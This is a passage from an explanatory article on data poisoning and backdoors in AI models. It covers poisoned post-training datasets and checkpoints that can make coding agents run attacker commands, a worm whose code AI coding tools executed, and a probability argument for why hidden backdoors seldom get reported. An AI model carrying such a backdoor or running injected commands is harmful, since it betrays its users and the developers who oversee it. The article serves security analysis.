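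Microsoft's most recent report on poisoning is also research. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. It focuses on post-training, the stage after pretraining, for which developers may download data or models made by others. An attacker who supplies such a dataset can include plain examples of the malicious behaviour, and one who supplies a checkpoint has already controlled its training, so neither has to estimate gradients for a hidden pipeline.

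In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online campaign that openly aims to damage commercial models. Participants publish false or corrupted material in the hope that future models will train on it, so the campaign is an attempted attack as well as a protest. It requires no gradients, and its effect on any model remains speculative. Developers can also detect indiscriminate poisoning more easily than any other kind.

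Security companies also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training. In June 2026 the Miasma worm, a program that copies itself between software projects, spread through 32 packages published under a Red Hat name before it reached Microsoft's code repositories. AI coding tools ran the malicious code, and NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* calls the packages poisoned. But the attackers changed software, not training data, and the models stayed the same.

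| Case | Attack or demonstration | Role of gradients | Effect on a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Attack by users | None | Offensive messages |
| Nightshade, from 2024 | Demonstration by its makers, then use by artists | Used to alter every picture | None shown |
| Miasma worm, 2026 | Attack on software, not on training data | None | None |
| "Poison AI" campaign, 2026 | Attempted attack and protest | None needed | None shown |
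| *Trained to betray*, 2026 | Research on a possible attack | None needed | None reported in its summary |

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Victims of a successful backdoor have little to report. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) observes that poisoned models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. Targeted poisoning is similarly hard to notice. If a baggage-screening classifier passes one dangerous bag, its operator will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

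Suppose that the operator does notice something. The attack becomes public only if someone also traces it to the training data and the company decides to publish. The probability of a public report is

$$q = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{traced} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{traced})$$

If, for illustration, a hidden backdoor has probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, then *q* is 4.5%, and the chance of hearing about none of ten independent attacks is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, or 63%. An attack that visibly lowers a product's quality might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which would reduce that chance to 8%. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread successful sabotage of overall quality than against hidden backdoors.

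Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, notes that victims are reluctant to reveal that their systems were compromised and that attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. The sabotage that becomes public may therefore consist mostly of attacks that failed or were meant to be seen.

Evidence that an attacker used gradients is even rarer, because an investigator who finds a poison must also work out how the attacker made it. Garbled text or a faint pattern in an image may give a clue, but a fluent document or a well-chosen set of ordinary examples may not. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own search, and write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. They call for forensic methods that could identify examples made with gradients after an attack. Similar methods for poisoning would need access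 to the training data, which only the developer of a closed model can provide.
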